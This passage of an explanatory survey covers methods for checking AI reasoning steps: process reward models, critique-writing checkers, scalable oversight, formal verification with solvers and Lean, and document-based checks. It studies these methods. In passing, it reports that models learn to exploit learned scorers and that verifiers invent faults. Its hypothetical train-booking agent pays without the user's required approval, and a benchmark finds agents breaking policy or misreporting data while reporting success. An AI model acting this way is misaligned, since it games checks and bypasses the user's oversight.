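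### Training a process reward model

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI set out the standard method in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It has five stages:

1. A version of GPT-4 writes solutions to competition maths problems, with each step on its own line.
2. A person reads each solution from the top and labels every step positive, negative or neutral. Labellers see the correct final answer but no worked solution, which might bias them towards one method.
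3. The labeller stops at the first negative step.
4. A second model, the PRM, learns to predict these labels. It makes one prediction after the last token of each step, and training raises the probability of the label that the person chose.
5. For a new solution, the PRM gives each step a probability of being correct. The product of these probabilities is the solution's score.

The labels cover more than soundness. According to the paper's account of the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. Elsewhere the paper says that a neutral step may be "subtly misleading", which seems to make it negative under the instructions. Counting neutral steps as negative hardly affected the results, lowering the share of problems solved from 78.2% to 77.4%.

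Labellers also needed some training to judge steps as a person would. Lightman and colleagues accepted labellers for the main phase only if they matched the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening problems, and kept checking the quality of their labels afterwards.

Labeling steps only up to the first error made the comparison with answer labels fairer. If a solution is correct throughout, both kinds of label give the same information. If it is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels add only the location of the first mistake.

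Suppose the PRM gives the four steps of a solution probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.95. The score is:

0.99 × 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36

The doubtful third step lowers the score of the whole solution, as it should. But multiplying the step scores also penalises longer solutions, as the five-step and ten-step splits showed earlier. Twenty steps at 0.98 each give 0.67, although none of them looks suspicious. A five-step solution with 0.93 for every step gets 0.70 and ranks higher.

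Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the step scores slightly penalizes long solutions. Using the lowest step score instead would avoid this penalty, and it did almost as well in their test, at 77.6%. The problem is larger for models that reason at length. *StepWiser* reports that most such open models produce more than 150 steps when a program splits their traces at blank lines. If each of 150 steps scored 0.98, the product would be about 0.05.

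A system can use these scores to decide when not to answer, as well as to pick the best of many solutions. When Uesato and colleagues let a model decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution had the lowest PRM scores, its error rate on the problems it answered fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

### The 2023 experiment

Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM on PRM800K, which has 800,000 labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They tested it on 500 other problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the PRM's top-ranked solution had the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems. This was a record in 2023, though current models solve these problems easily. The ORM did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

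The team also used recent exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per question. These included AP exams, which are American tests of college-level material for school pupils, and the AMC, a mathematics competition.

| Exam | Questions | ORM | PRM | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
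| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, while the ORM did worse than choosing the most common answer on all three AP exams. The PRM's lead over the ORM was smallest on the competition questions, at about four percentage points.

These tests graded only final answers, so they show that judging steps helps to find right answers, but they do not measure how many of the chosen solutions were sound. The PRM could miss errors, as it did on a problem in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The PRM accepted a solution that counted five ways out of 30 for the bags to end up with the same contents, and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour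 he received and can return either, so there are ten ways and the answer is 1/3.

A PRM learns little from obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly chose "convincing" wrong answers for labelling, meaning solutions that the current PRM scored highly but whose final answers were wrong. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. The team did this over ten rounds, retraining the PRM between rounds. They estimate that this selection makes labels about 2.6 times more efficient than choosing solutions at random, based on experiments with smaller models in which the large PRM replaced human labellers. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions ended correctly, which limits the data's use for studying wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

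It also made the main comparison uneven, as Lightman and colleagues point out. The PRM learned from selected solutions, most of them wrong, while the ORM learned from a random sample about ten times as large. To compare the methods on equal terms, the team trained small reward models on identical solutions, again using the large PRM as the labeller. Step labels gave better results than answer labels at every dataset size. Among the models trained on whole-solution labels, those using the large PRM's verdicts also did better than those using an answer check. The team attributes this to hidden errors, which an answer check misses. This is evidence that such errors can harm training even when only the final answer counts, although it relies on a model's judgement of the steps.

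The result seems to conflict with Uesato and colleagues' finding that both kinds of supervision led to similar final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, since PRM800K has about 80 times as many step labels and the advantage of step labels grew with the amount of data.

The experiment does not refute DeepSeek's objection that models learn to exploit a learned scorer. On the easiest fifth of the problems, choosing among more solutions slightly lowered the ORM's accuracy, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly. The PRM's accuracy did not fall. But the team used the PRM only to choose among finished solutions. They never trained GPT-4 to raise the PRM's scores, which would have been a much harder test.

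### Checkers that write a critique first

A PRM of this kind gives a number without a reason. Many later checkers write out an analysis of a step before they judge it, as a human marker might. This lets the checker use more computation on hard steps, and it lets people review the analysis.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, used PRM800K to build a checker. They had an open reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions in the dataset, and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdict on every step matched the human label. They then fine-tuned other models on these critiques. In one sample, the resulting checker reviews a solution to a problem about a 4 by 2 by 2 block with a unit cube cut from one corner. It recomputes the original surface area as 40, then checks whether the cut changes it and finds that the cut removes three unit faces and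 exposes three new ones.

The 1,000 critiques drew on only about 8,000 human labels, but the checker beat a conventional PRM trained on about 712,000 by up to 8 points on ProcessBench. It also did better on physics and programming, although all its training examples were mathematical. The human labels still mattered. Selecting critiques that agreed with the final answer instead of the step labels gave Khalifa and colleagues almost twice as many examples but a substantially worse checker.

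*StepWiser* tests more directly whether writing the critique helps. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a judge that wrote an analysis scored 60.5 on ProcessBench, and one with the same kind of training but no written analysis scored 47.9. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 36.2 and 34.3, so the benefit of writing an analysis seems to depend on how well the judge can already reason. The best version reached 61.9, against 39.7 for a conventional classifier. *StepWiser* also used its judge while a model was writing, and the model deleted each passage the judge rejected and tried again, up to five times. This raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 73.3% to as much as 79.0%.

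*StepWiser* judges steps in the manner of a human marker, but its labels come from continuing each solution many times and counting the right answers, rather than from human judgment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such labels remain tied to the final answer.

A written critique can also be wrong when the verdict is right. DeepSeek, which had left step scores out of R1, met this problem when it trained a model to grade whole proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, had experts score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. Their verifier listed a proof's faults, gave a score, and earned:

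reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that matched the expert's score of 0.5 got the full reward, even if it had invented the fault it described. The team therefore trained a second checker on experts' ratings of critiques and multiplied the verifier's reward by this checker's rating, so an invented fault could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate. However, the second checker supplied those ratings, so the verifier was improving on the same measure used to train it.

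*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar fault in models that compare two responses. When training rewards only the final preference, the models learn to write justifications for a choice they have already made. The argument for checking a solver's steps therefore applies to the checker's steps too.

Khalifa and colleagues found other weaknesses. Their checker's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them poor measures of uncertainty. Once it has marked one step as wrong, it is also more likely to mark later steps as wrong.

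### Steps beyond people's skill

The main objection to this view is that people can't judge steps they don't understand. Uesato and colleagues give the example of laying out a computer chip. A program can measure the power consumption and area of a finished layout, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) makes the same point about health advice and geopolitical analysis, which non-specialists can't reliably assess. The problem grows as models improve, because fewer people can follow their work.

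Ought's approach was to divide the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) agrees that this helps when each piece is easier to judge than the whole. But experts still disagree about some pieces, such as how much one experiment reveals about whether a model is scheming. Specialists can also combine partial knowledge. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), experts rule out wrong options within their own fields when none of them could choose the right one. However, this method checks only the answers, not the steps behind them.

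Another reply is to have models help people. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a fault someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Someone who overlooked the missing factor of two in the ball problem could probably confirm it once told that Bob has two balls of that colour.

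People's judgement may not improve much with such help, though. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested simple aids on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. In one study, arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and found that the human judges had probably benefited from knowing things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which supports having models argue before a weaker judge, cites tests in which every method of oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

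Farquhar and colleagues would instead limit a system to plans that people can already judge, in steps no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. This would also exclude good ideas that nobody yet understands. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of the game, that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who had to approve each move in advance would probably have rejected it.

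## The view that only proofs, programs and documents can check a step

Experts misjudged AlphaGo's 37th move partly because it didn't look like a good move. A program that applies fixed rules can check whether a step follows regardless of how strange or familiar it looks. Supporters of this view want each step checked by such a program, or at least against a document that anyone can consult.

People who hold this view distrust the opinions of both people and models because opinions vary. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that human feedback and model judges give inconsistent verdicts. A logic solver returns the same verdict each time it gets the same formula, and fluent wording can't affect its verdict because it receives only the formula. That matters most in training, given the reward hacking that DeepSeek saw with learned scorers.

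Models may be especially bad at checking their own steps. In *SAFE*, Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026) had five models answer questions that require facts from several documents. When each model checked its own steps as it went, average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2%. Accuracy rose only for Llama-3.1-8B, which had been the least accurate of the five.

### Testing a step by refutation

The usual logical check begins with formalisation, in which a translator, typically a language model, writes the accepted premises and the new conclusion as formulas that software can process. A program called a solver then looks for a way to make the premises and the negation of the conclusion all true at once. If these contradict one another, the conclusion can't be false while the premises are true, so it follows from them.

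Take a three-line argument:

- Every bird lays eggs.
- The penguin is a bird.
- So the penguin lays eggs.

The solver receives these formulas:

- For every x, if Bird(x) then LaysEggs(x)
- Bird(penguin)
- not LaysEggs(penguin)

The two premises imply LaysEggs(penguin), which contradicts the negated conclusion, so the step passes. If the conclusion had been that the penguin can fly, the solver would have found no contradiction, because the premises don't connect birds with flying. It could then output a situation in which both premises are true and the penguin can't fly, which shows that the conclusion doesn't follow.

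Changing the first premise to "Every bird and every mammal lays eggs" makes it false, since nearly all mammals give birth to live young. But the new formula still gives LaysEggs(penguin), which contradicts the negated conclusion, so the check passes. The step is valid but not sound. Its conclusion is also true, so checking the answer would not expose the false premise either. That would require comparing the premise with the facts, and the solver has no information beyond the formulas.

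Contradictory premises cause a different problem. If a trace includes both the premise that the penguin is a bird and the premise that it isn't, the formulas contradict one another whatever the conclusion is, so the solver would certify any conclusion, even an unrelated one. A careful check therefore also tests whether the premises can all be true together.

### LogicTrack

Hu and colleagues apply this test while a model is still writing. Their system, LogicTrack, makes the model set out each step in three parts: the premises it uses, any background knowledge it relies on (such as "a father is a parent") and the conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the parts into formulas, and a widely used solver called Z3 tests them. Each step gets a score:

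step score = λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part. Fidelity is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and the premises are consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, and 0 if the premises refute it or the translation is still malformed after several attempts. A step that the solver can't decide gets partial credit, because it may be correct but too hard for the solver.

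If a step scores below 0.8, the model receives a note on what failed and rewrites it. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring version and moves on, so a finished trace can still contain steps that failed.

Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight sets of problems, including logic puzzles, science questions and tax law. They measured the share of problems on which a model reached the right answer with every step verified. The method raised this share from 21.5% to 46.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9.2% to 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of right answers overall rose much less, from 70.7% to 78.5% for GPT-4o-mini and from 55.1% to 56.8% for Llama. On the tax problems, though, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's steps that failed verification rose from 55.0% to 68.4%.

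The increase in verified steps is weaker evidence of sounder reasoning than it looks, because the same checker determined which steps were rewritten and which counted as verified. Rewriting steps until the checker accepts them raises the count whether or not more steps are sound. Comparing a sample of the translations with the original wording by hand would help show whether the increase reflects sounder steps.

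The solver also does less of the checking than the name "formal verification" suggests. GPT-4o-mini writes the formulas and judges whether the background knowledge conflicts with the problem, with instructions to be lenient and flag only direct conflicts. This judgement may affect the answers as much as the solver does. On the tax problems, Llama's accuracy was 52.9% without LogicTrack, 62.5% with the verification score alone and 64.0% with the fidelity score alone. However, the number of steps that passed verification did depend on the solver. The share of Llama's steps that failed rose from 39.1% to 48.8% with the fidelity score alone, but fell to 7.9% with the verification score alone.

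To teach models to backtrack without a solver, Hu and colleagues also trained them on about 6,000 traces, many of which showed a rejected step followed by its correction. Llama then answered 68.1% of the problems correctly, more than with the solver, but a smaller share of its steps passed verification. In one sample, a trained model discards the statement that Sally, a "yumpus", is not opaque. The step is sound, because the problem says that no yumpus is opaque, but it doesn't help answer the question of whether Sally is bitter. The model seems to have learned to drop useless steps as well as invalid ones.

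### SymStep

*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler program on logic-grid puzzles, in which clues determine, for example, who owns which pet and who lives in which house. A model can contradict itself on these puzzles. In one trace, it works out that Adam is the engineer but lists him as the teacher in its final answer.

SymStep lets the model make only one claim at a time, in a fixed format such as "Alice, pet, Cat". A program keeps a grid of the values still possible for each person. When it accepts the claim that Alice has the cat, it removes the cat from everyone else's options, and if someone then has only one pet left, it fills that in too. It rejects any claim the grid has ruled out, or that would leave someone with no options, and returns the reason to the model. A second version, SymStep+G, also names the undecided cell with the fewest remaining options as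 a hint after each accepted claim.

This check is weaker than refutation. LogicTrack's solver tests whether a conclusion must be true, while SymStep's program tests only whether a claim could be true given the claims already accepted. The grid doesn't contain the clues, so the program can't check whether the model has read them correctly. In one puzzle with three people, the model had already given Alice the cat, which left a dog and a fish. It correctly claimed that Carol has the fish. The program would also have accepted the claim that Carol has the dog, and would then have marked a wrong final answer as verified.

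On 35 puzzles from a public collection, Claude Haiku solved none by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 28 with the check, and 34 with the check and hints. The score of zero calls for some caution, because it means Haiku failed even the smallest puzzles, which have only two houses. In another comparison, the program that read the unaided models' answers missed Claude Sonnet's because of their format, and Usmanova and colleagues say those scores need to be measured again. SymStep's answers come directly from the grid, so this fault could not affect them.

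The hints contributed more to the gain than catching errors did. When Usmanova and colleagues ran six puzzles three times each, Haiku solved all 18 runs with hints alone and 13 with the check alone. In the other five, it got stuck without contradicting itself. The hints came from the program, so their success shows that its bookkeeping was useful but is little evidence for the value of checking steps. The fixed format also lowered accuracy on 35 algebra questions, where SymStep without hints got 66% right, compared with 89% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

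### Checking claims with a chess engine

Many subjects can't be reduced to logical formulas, but a program can still judge particular claims in them. For chess, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human player. Their paper, *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, calls the method verifiable process supervision.

Kim and colleagues first trained models on 10,000 chess positions to analyse candidate moves in a fixed format. For each candidate, the model had to write what the move captures, whether it gives check, how play would probably continue and how likely the player is to win. Because these claims always appeared in the same places, a simple program could extract them and compare them with Stockfish's analysis. The researchers then continued the training in two ways. In one, they rewarded only the final move, which a small neural network scored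 by its chance of winning. In the other, they also rewarded correct claims, and gave more weight to the kinds of claim the model was getting wrong.

| Model | Reward | Best move found | Average win-rate error (0 to 1) | Move agrees with the trace's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None (format training only) | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Final move | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
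| Qwen3-8B | Final move and claims | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None (format training only) | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Final move | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Final move and claims | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

When only the move was rewarded, accuracy more than doubled, but the analysis got worse. In more than two-thirds of positions, the Llama model chose a move other than the one it had rated highest. Rewarding both the move and the claims fixed most of this without reducing accuracy.

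Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small model on GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Uesato and colleagues had used. Training on answers raised accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of solutions whose final answer matched their reasoning fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. When the researchers also rewarded correct arithmetic and consistency, accuracy was 76.3% and the share of matching solutions rose to 88.9%. Correct arithmetic statements made up 90.5% of the total, compared with 65.8% after training on answers alone. This is evidence that training on answers does not reliably make steps sounder.

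The chess claims were still often wrong. Even the better Qwen model misstated the chance of winning by an average of 0.218, and only 37.6% of the moves in its predicted continuations matched Stockfish's. Stockfish's verdicts are also estimates. It measures an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, and a standard formula converts this into a percentage chance of winning:

win rate = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

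An advantage of one pawn (c = 100) gives 59%. Kim and colleagues gave full credit for claims within a set distance of the engine's figure, partly because the engine's evaluations vary a little. Their checker also tests only the claims that the format requires, so a false remark elsewhere in the trace would go undetected.

### Checking steps against documents

For factual questions, steps can be checked against a set of documents. In SAFE, Kwon and colleagues break the reasoning into steps that each link two things by one relation. For a question about the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*, a film, the steps would be "*3000 Nights* – director – Mai Masri" and "Mai Masri – nationality – Palestinian". After each step, a checker looks for support in the supplied passages. If it finds none, it explains the fault and suggests a correction.

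SAFE was tested on 3,000 questions from three public collections. Each question came with ten passages that included the necessary evidence and some distractions. With SAFE, the five models averaged 85.6% accuracy, compared with 76.7% without a checker. The gain was largest on the hardest collection, where accuracy rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. These figures measure final answers, so they show that the checker's advice was useful but not how often it judged steps correctly.

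Although the standard is outside the model, the checker is itself a language model, a version of Qwen3-8B that Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned on 11,500 examples of good and bad steps. It judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it can misread the passage. Unlike a solver's result, a SAFE verdict can therefore be affected by wording, but anyone can read the passage and check the verdict.

Checking against documents also exposed faults in the answer keys. In the *3000 Nights* question, Masri is Palestinian according to the passage, but the key gives Lebanon. Another question asks where a film's composer died, and the passages give only the year. Kwon and colleagues also used a language model to screen out questions with no path from the passages to the answer, which removed between 2.6% and 14.2% of the questions in each part of the collections. The model wrongly rejected some good questions,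 including one that only required comparing two directors' birth dates.

Support from a document is also different from truth. For one question about Lauren Bacall's husband, the only relevant fact in the passages is that she and Humphrey Bogart starred in a radio series together. A step based on their being married is true but fails the check. Kwon and colleagues deliberately removed a necessary passage and trained the checker to write a search query. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 85.8% once the models received the search results. A failed check can therefore be a reason to look for more evidence before rejecting the step.

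### Labelling the steps of a plan

Some problems have rules so exact that a program can label every possible step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels, written in a formal language that states what each action requires and changes. At each point in a problem, they drew several possible actions at random. A planner, which is a program that finds the shortest route to the goal, then gave each one of five labels:

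| Label | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-executable | The rules do not allow the action here | 0 |
| Dead end | The goal can no longer be reached | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | The best plan must now return to an earlier state | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | The action is allowed but lies on no best plan | 0.75 |
| Optimal | The action lies on a best plan | 1 |

Only the first label marks a broken rule, so most of the scale measures whether a step is useful rather than whether it is valid. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but makes the puzzle unsolvable, because the player can't pull the box out again. That move would score 0.25.

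The method produced 984,974 labelled steps from 14,714 problems in 11 kinds of puzzle, without human annotators or a language model. That is more than the 800,000 human labels in PRM800K. Pisano and Navigli then translated the steps into ordinary language and used them to train process reward models (PRMs). Adding the planning data to existing mathematical data improved these models, especially on problems outside mathematics.

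The precision of the labels doesn't carry over to the PRM, however. When it scores a step in a legal argument, no planner checks the score.

### When the software checks a different claim

Any check that relies on formalisation can fail if the translation is wrong, because the software checks only the translation. Suppose a trace argues that most birds can fly and that the penguin is a bird, so the penguin can fly. If the translator writes "every bird" instead of "most birds", the solver will correctly find the translated argument valid, even though the original step is invalid.

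*FaithSieve* (2026) describes two ways this can happen when Lean is used to check a written proof. The formal statement may misstate the written claim, as with the birds, or the software may prove something larger than the step by a route that avoids the step's error. A powerful automatic prover makes the second problem worse because it relies less on the written argument.

Because of how Lean handles missing values, a mistranslation can look harmless. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation x + y − n = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but n does not exist, since x = n and y = 0 always solve the equation. One natural way to write "the smallest number such that" in Lean returns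 0 when there is no such number. Lean then sets n = 0 and r = 1 and accepts the theorem, without warning the reader that the n in the textbook doesn't exist.

Bastounis and colleagues use a more general version of this example to prove that no program can always determine whether such a definition refers to anything. This would be true even of a program that could solve the halting problem, the unsolvable task of predicting whether any given program will stop. The result rules out a translator that can always determine whether a text has a faithful translation. It doesn't show how often translators fail on ordinary proofs, most of which don't depend on unsolvable equations.

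AI translations of mathematics into Lean have had serious faults even without such traps. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Meta's paper, the translation of one book covered 56% of its target statements. Jack McCarthy inspected that translation and could not find one statement without a fatal error. Meta had mostly used other AI models to check whether the translations kept their meaning. Bastounis and colleagues report these complaints from an online discussion among Lean users, so they are evidence of serious faults in the parts people inspected but don't establish an error rate for all 26 books.

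Translation can also make a checker reject correct reasoning. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that turns written proofs into Lean and comments on them. In tests, experts reviewed 137 proofs from user studies and found 56 fully correct. The system reported an error in 11 of these and called another 4 incomplete, so it failed more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

Judging the translations is difficult too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examined 54 translations that Lean had accepted as well formed but that a judge had rejected as unfaithful. A later review judged some of the rejections mistaken, and Lean provided evidence on 15 of these. In 4 cases, it proved that the rejected translation was equivalent to one that human reviewers had accepted. Such a proof doesn't show that a translation is faithful, because equivalent statements can make different claims. "There are infinitely many odd numbers"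 and "there are infinitely many primes" are both theorems, so each trivially implies the other, but nobody would accept one as a translation of the other.

### Three questions about a computer-checked proof

In autumn 2026, OpenAI released proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, some with versions in Lean. One proves that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can stop being smooth after a finite time. Readers may want to know whether the theorem is proved, whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind, or whether the written argument is sound. Lean directly checks only the first. If it accepts a proof with no gaps or added assumptions, the formal statement is a theorem.

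People have to read the wording and definitions of the theorem Lean checked to tell whether it is the intended one, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the Navier–Stokes theorem to be correct. They argue that Lean has not shown the written argument to be right, though they do not claim it is wrong.

They demonstrate the gap with a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are non-negative. Both claims are wrong. At x = 0, the original expression is 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write this argument in Lean. It returned a proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted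 the proof might conclude that the written version was sound.

In a second example, the written proof is correct but the formal one uses a different argument. A symmetric matrix is a square table of numbers whose rows match its columns, and its trace is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. The theorem is that the square of such a matrix never has a negative trace. The written proof first changes coordinates so that only the diagonal entries remain. ChatGPT's formal proof instead shows directly that the trace is a sum of squares, such as a² + 2b² + d² for a matrix with rows (a, b) and (b, d). Lean therefore never checked the change of coordinates.

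Bastounis and colleagues then compared two passages of OpenAI's paper with the closest Lean code. In one, the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the first m + 4 derivatives of another function. The Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves something weaker than the paper states. The difference comes from an infinite sum in which the paper uses a third power and the Lean code uses a fourth. The paper's sum converges, so this mismatch is no reason to suspect a mistake.

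The other passage bounds a quantity involving pressure, as part of a proof that two solutions must be the same. The written bound depends on one measure of the flow, while the Lean bound depends on two. The written argument also relies on a theorem from earlier literature, which the Lean proof replaces with other inequalities. If OpenAI's paper had misapplied that theorem, the Lean proof would not have revealed the error.

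This is a case study of passages that Bastounis and colleagues chose rather than drew at random, so it gives no error rate. They also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies, and told it in the prompts that they were concerned about the translation. The model took about three minutes per passage, whereas they describe their own checking by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. The study shows that a major AI proof contains mismatches, but not that they are common or that any of them hides a mistake.

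| Case | Lean accepts a proof | Formal statement is the intended one | Written argument is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic expression | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetric matrix | Yes | Yes | Yes, but Lean checked another argument |
| Number that does not exist | Yes | No | No |
| Navier–Stokes theorem | Yes | Yes | Not settled by Lean |

Such mismatches follow from how AI systems usually produce formal proofs. A system revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, and Lean accepts any valid proof of the statement. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean's rules treat any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so Lean doesn't distinguish a proof that follows the written one from a proof that departs from it.

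Some projects therefore check the argument as well as the statement. *AIProver* (2026) requires each intermediate result in the written proof to appear in the Lean version with a matching statement, and the main proof to use it in the same place. The Lean version must also follow the same method, such as proof by contradiction, and may not just cite a library theorem that already contains the result. *Unit* (2026), a new proof checker, compares the names of the lemmas and definitions used in the two versions so that a reader can see how they correspond. This comparison requires a longer and more explicit written proof than usual.

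These methods narrow the gap, but a person or a language model still has to judge meaning. AIProver's checklist consists largely of instructions for a language model. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* sets out five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow one of Euclid's proofs. A short program can test whether the steps come in the same order, but human experts decide whether each formal step makes the same claim as the matching sentence in Euclid.

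## The view that the people who rely on the reasoning set the standard

A checked proof establishes only the statement that someone chose to prove. In *Why Correct Answers Are Not Enough*, Yang (2026) imagines an AI system that plans public services for several districts. Software has confirmed a proof that no permitted plan costs less than the system's plan, but residents of some districts object that they would wait far too long. They dispute the requirements, not the proof, because the requirements never limited waiting times. No further proof can show what the requirements should have been.

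On this view, whether a step is sound depends partly on facts and logic and partly on standards set by the people who use the reasoning or are affected by its results.

### Steps that no fact can settle

Suppose a pupil who has learned to solve quadratics only by factorising asks for help with x² − 5x + 6 = 0. A tutor that applies the quadratic formula gets x = 2 and x = 3 by sound algebra, but the pupil can't follow it. Both methods are equally good algebra, and factorising into (x − 2)(x − 3) is better here only because the pupil has been taught it.

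Teachers also decide how much working a pupil may leave out. For *MathEDU*, Hsu, Tang and Yen (2025) collected 4,048 solutions to word problems from six university students and had three experts in mathematics education mark them. GPT-3.5 often marked a solution wrong because the student had skipped some calculations on the way to the right answer. Largely for this reason, its F1 score for judging whole solutions was 33.8%, against 94.7% for o1-mini. A teacher who requires full working might also mark those solutions wrong.

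Even o1-mini could give a student the wrong kind of help. When one student set up a ratio incorrectly, the teacher pointed out the overlooked condition and gave the right equation. The model instead worked through the whole problem to the correct answer, without clearly explaining what was wrong with the student's equation.

Clinicians have a similar problem with guidelines. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* that guidelines vary with region and available resources, and change as evidence accumulates. The same step can therefore follow the guideline in one hospital and break it in another. Medical evidence informs each guideline, but it does not determine which one a clinician has to follow.

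### The right ticket without the approval

The problem is sharper for an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment system. Suppose Amira asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable train ticket to Leeds that gets her there before noon. She also tells it to show her the ticket and wait for her approval before paying. The agent's trace has four steps:

1. Three trains arrive before noon. The tickets cost £64 (non-refundable), £78 (refundable) and £91 (refundable).
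2. The £64 ticket is not refundable, so it is out.
3. The cheapest remaining ticket costs £78.
4. This ticket meets all her conditions, so the agent can pay for it now.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound. Step 4 accounts for Amira's condition on the ticket but not her condition on the purchase. A check of the final booking would find the right ticket, and a check against the timetable would confirm every price. A logic solver would reject step 4 only if someone had included the approval among its premises.

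Amira might well have said yes, but by not pausing, the agent took away her chance to mention that her meeting had moved. If it had written "Amira has approved", the step would also have contained a false statement, which a check of her messages would have revealed.

### Turning wishes into rules

One way to measure such steps is to write each wish as a rule that a checker can apply. Amira's wish becomes: "After the agent shows the ticket, and before it calls the payment tool, there must be a message from the user approving it." A program can search the log and find no such message.

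Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested this approach on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, both with written policies. Three models attempted each task four times. The benchmark checked whether the task ended correctly. GPT-5 then read the policy and the transcript and applied six tests, such as whether the agent followed the policy, reported data accurately and respected the customer's stated preferences. A successful attempt counted only if it passed all six.

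| Model | Shop: completed | Shop: completed and passed all six | Airline: completed | Airline: completed and passed all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation. On the shop tasks, Mistral scored higher than Kimi by the usual measure but lower by the stricter one. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% of the flags, though this check can't show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

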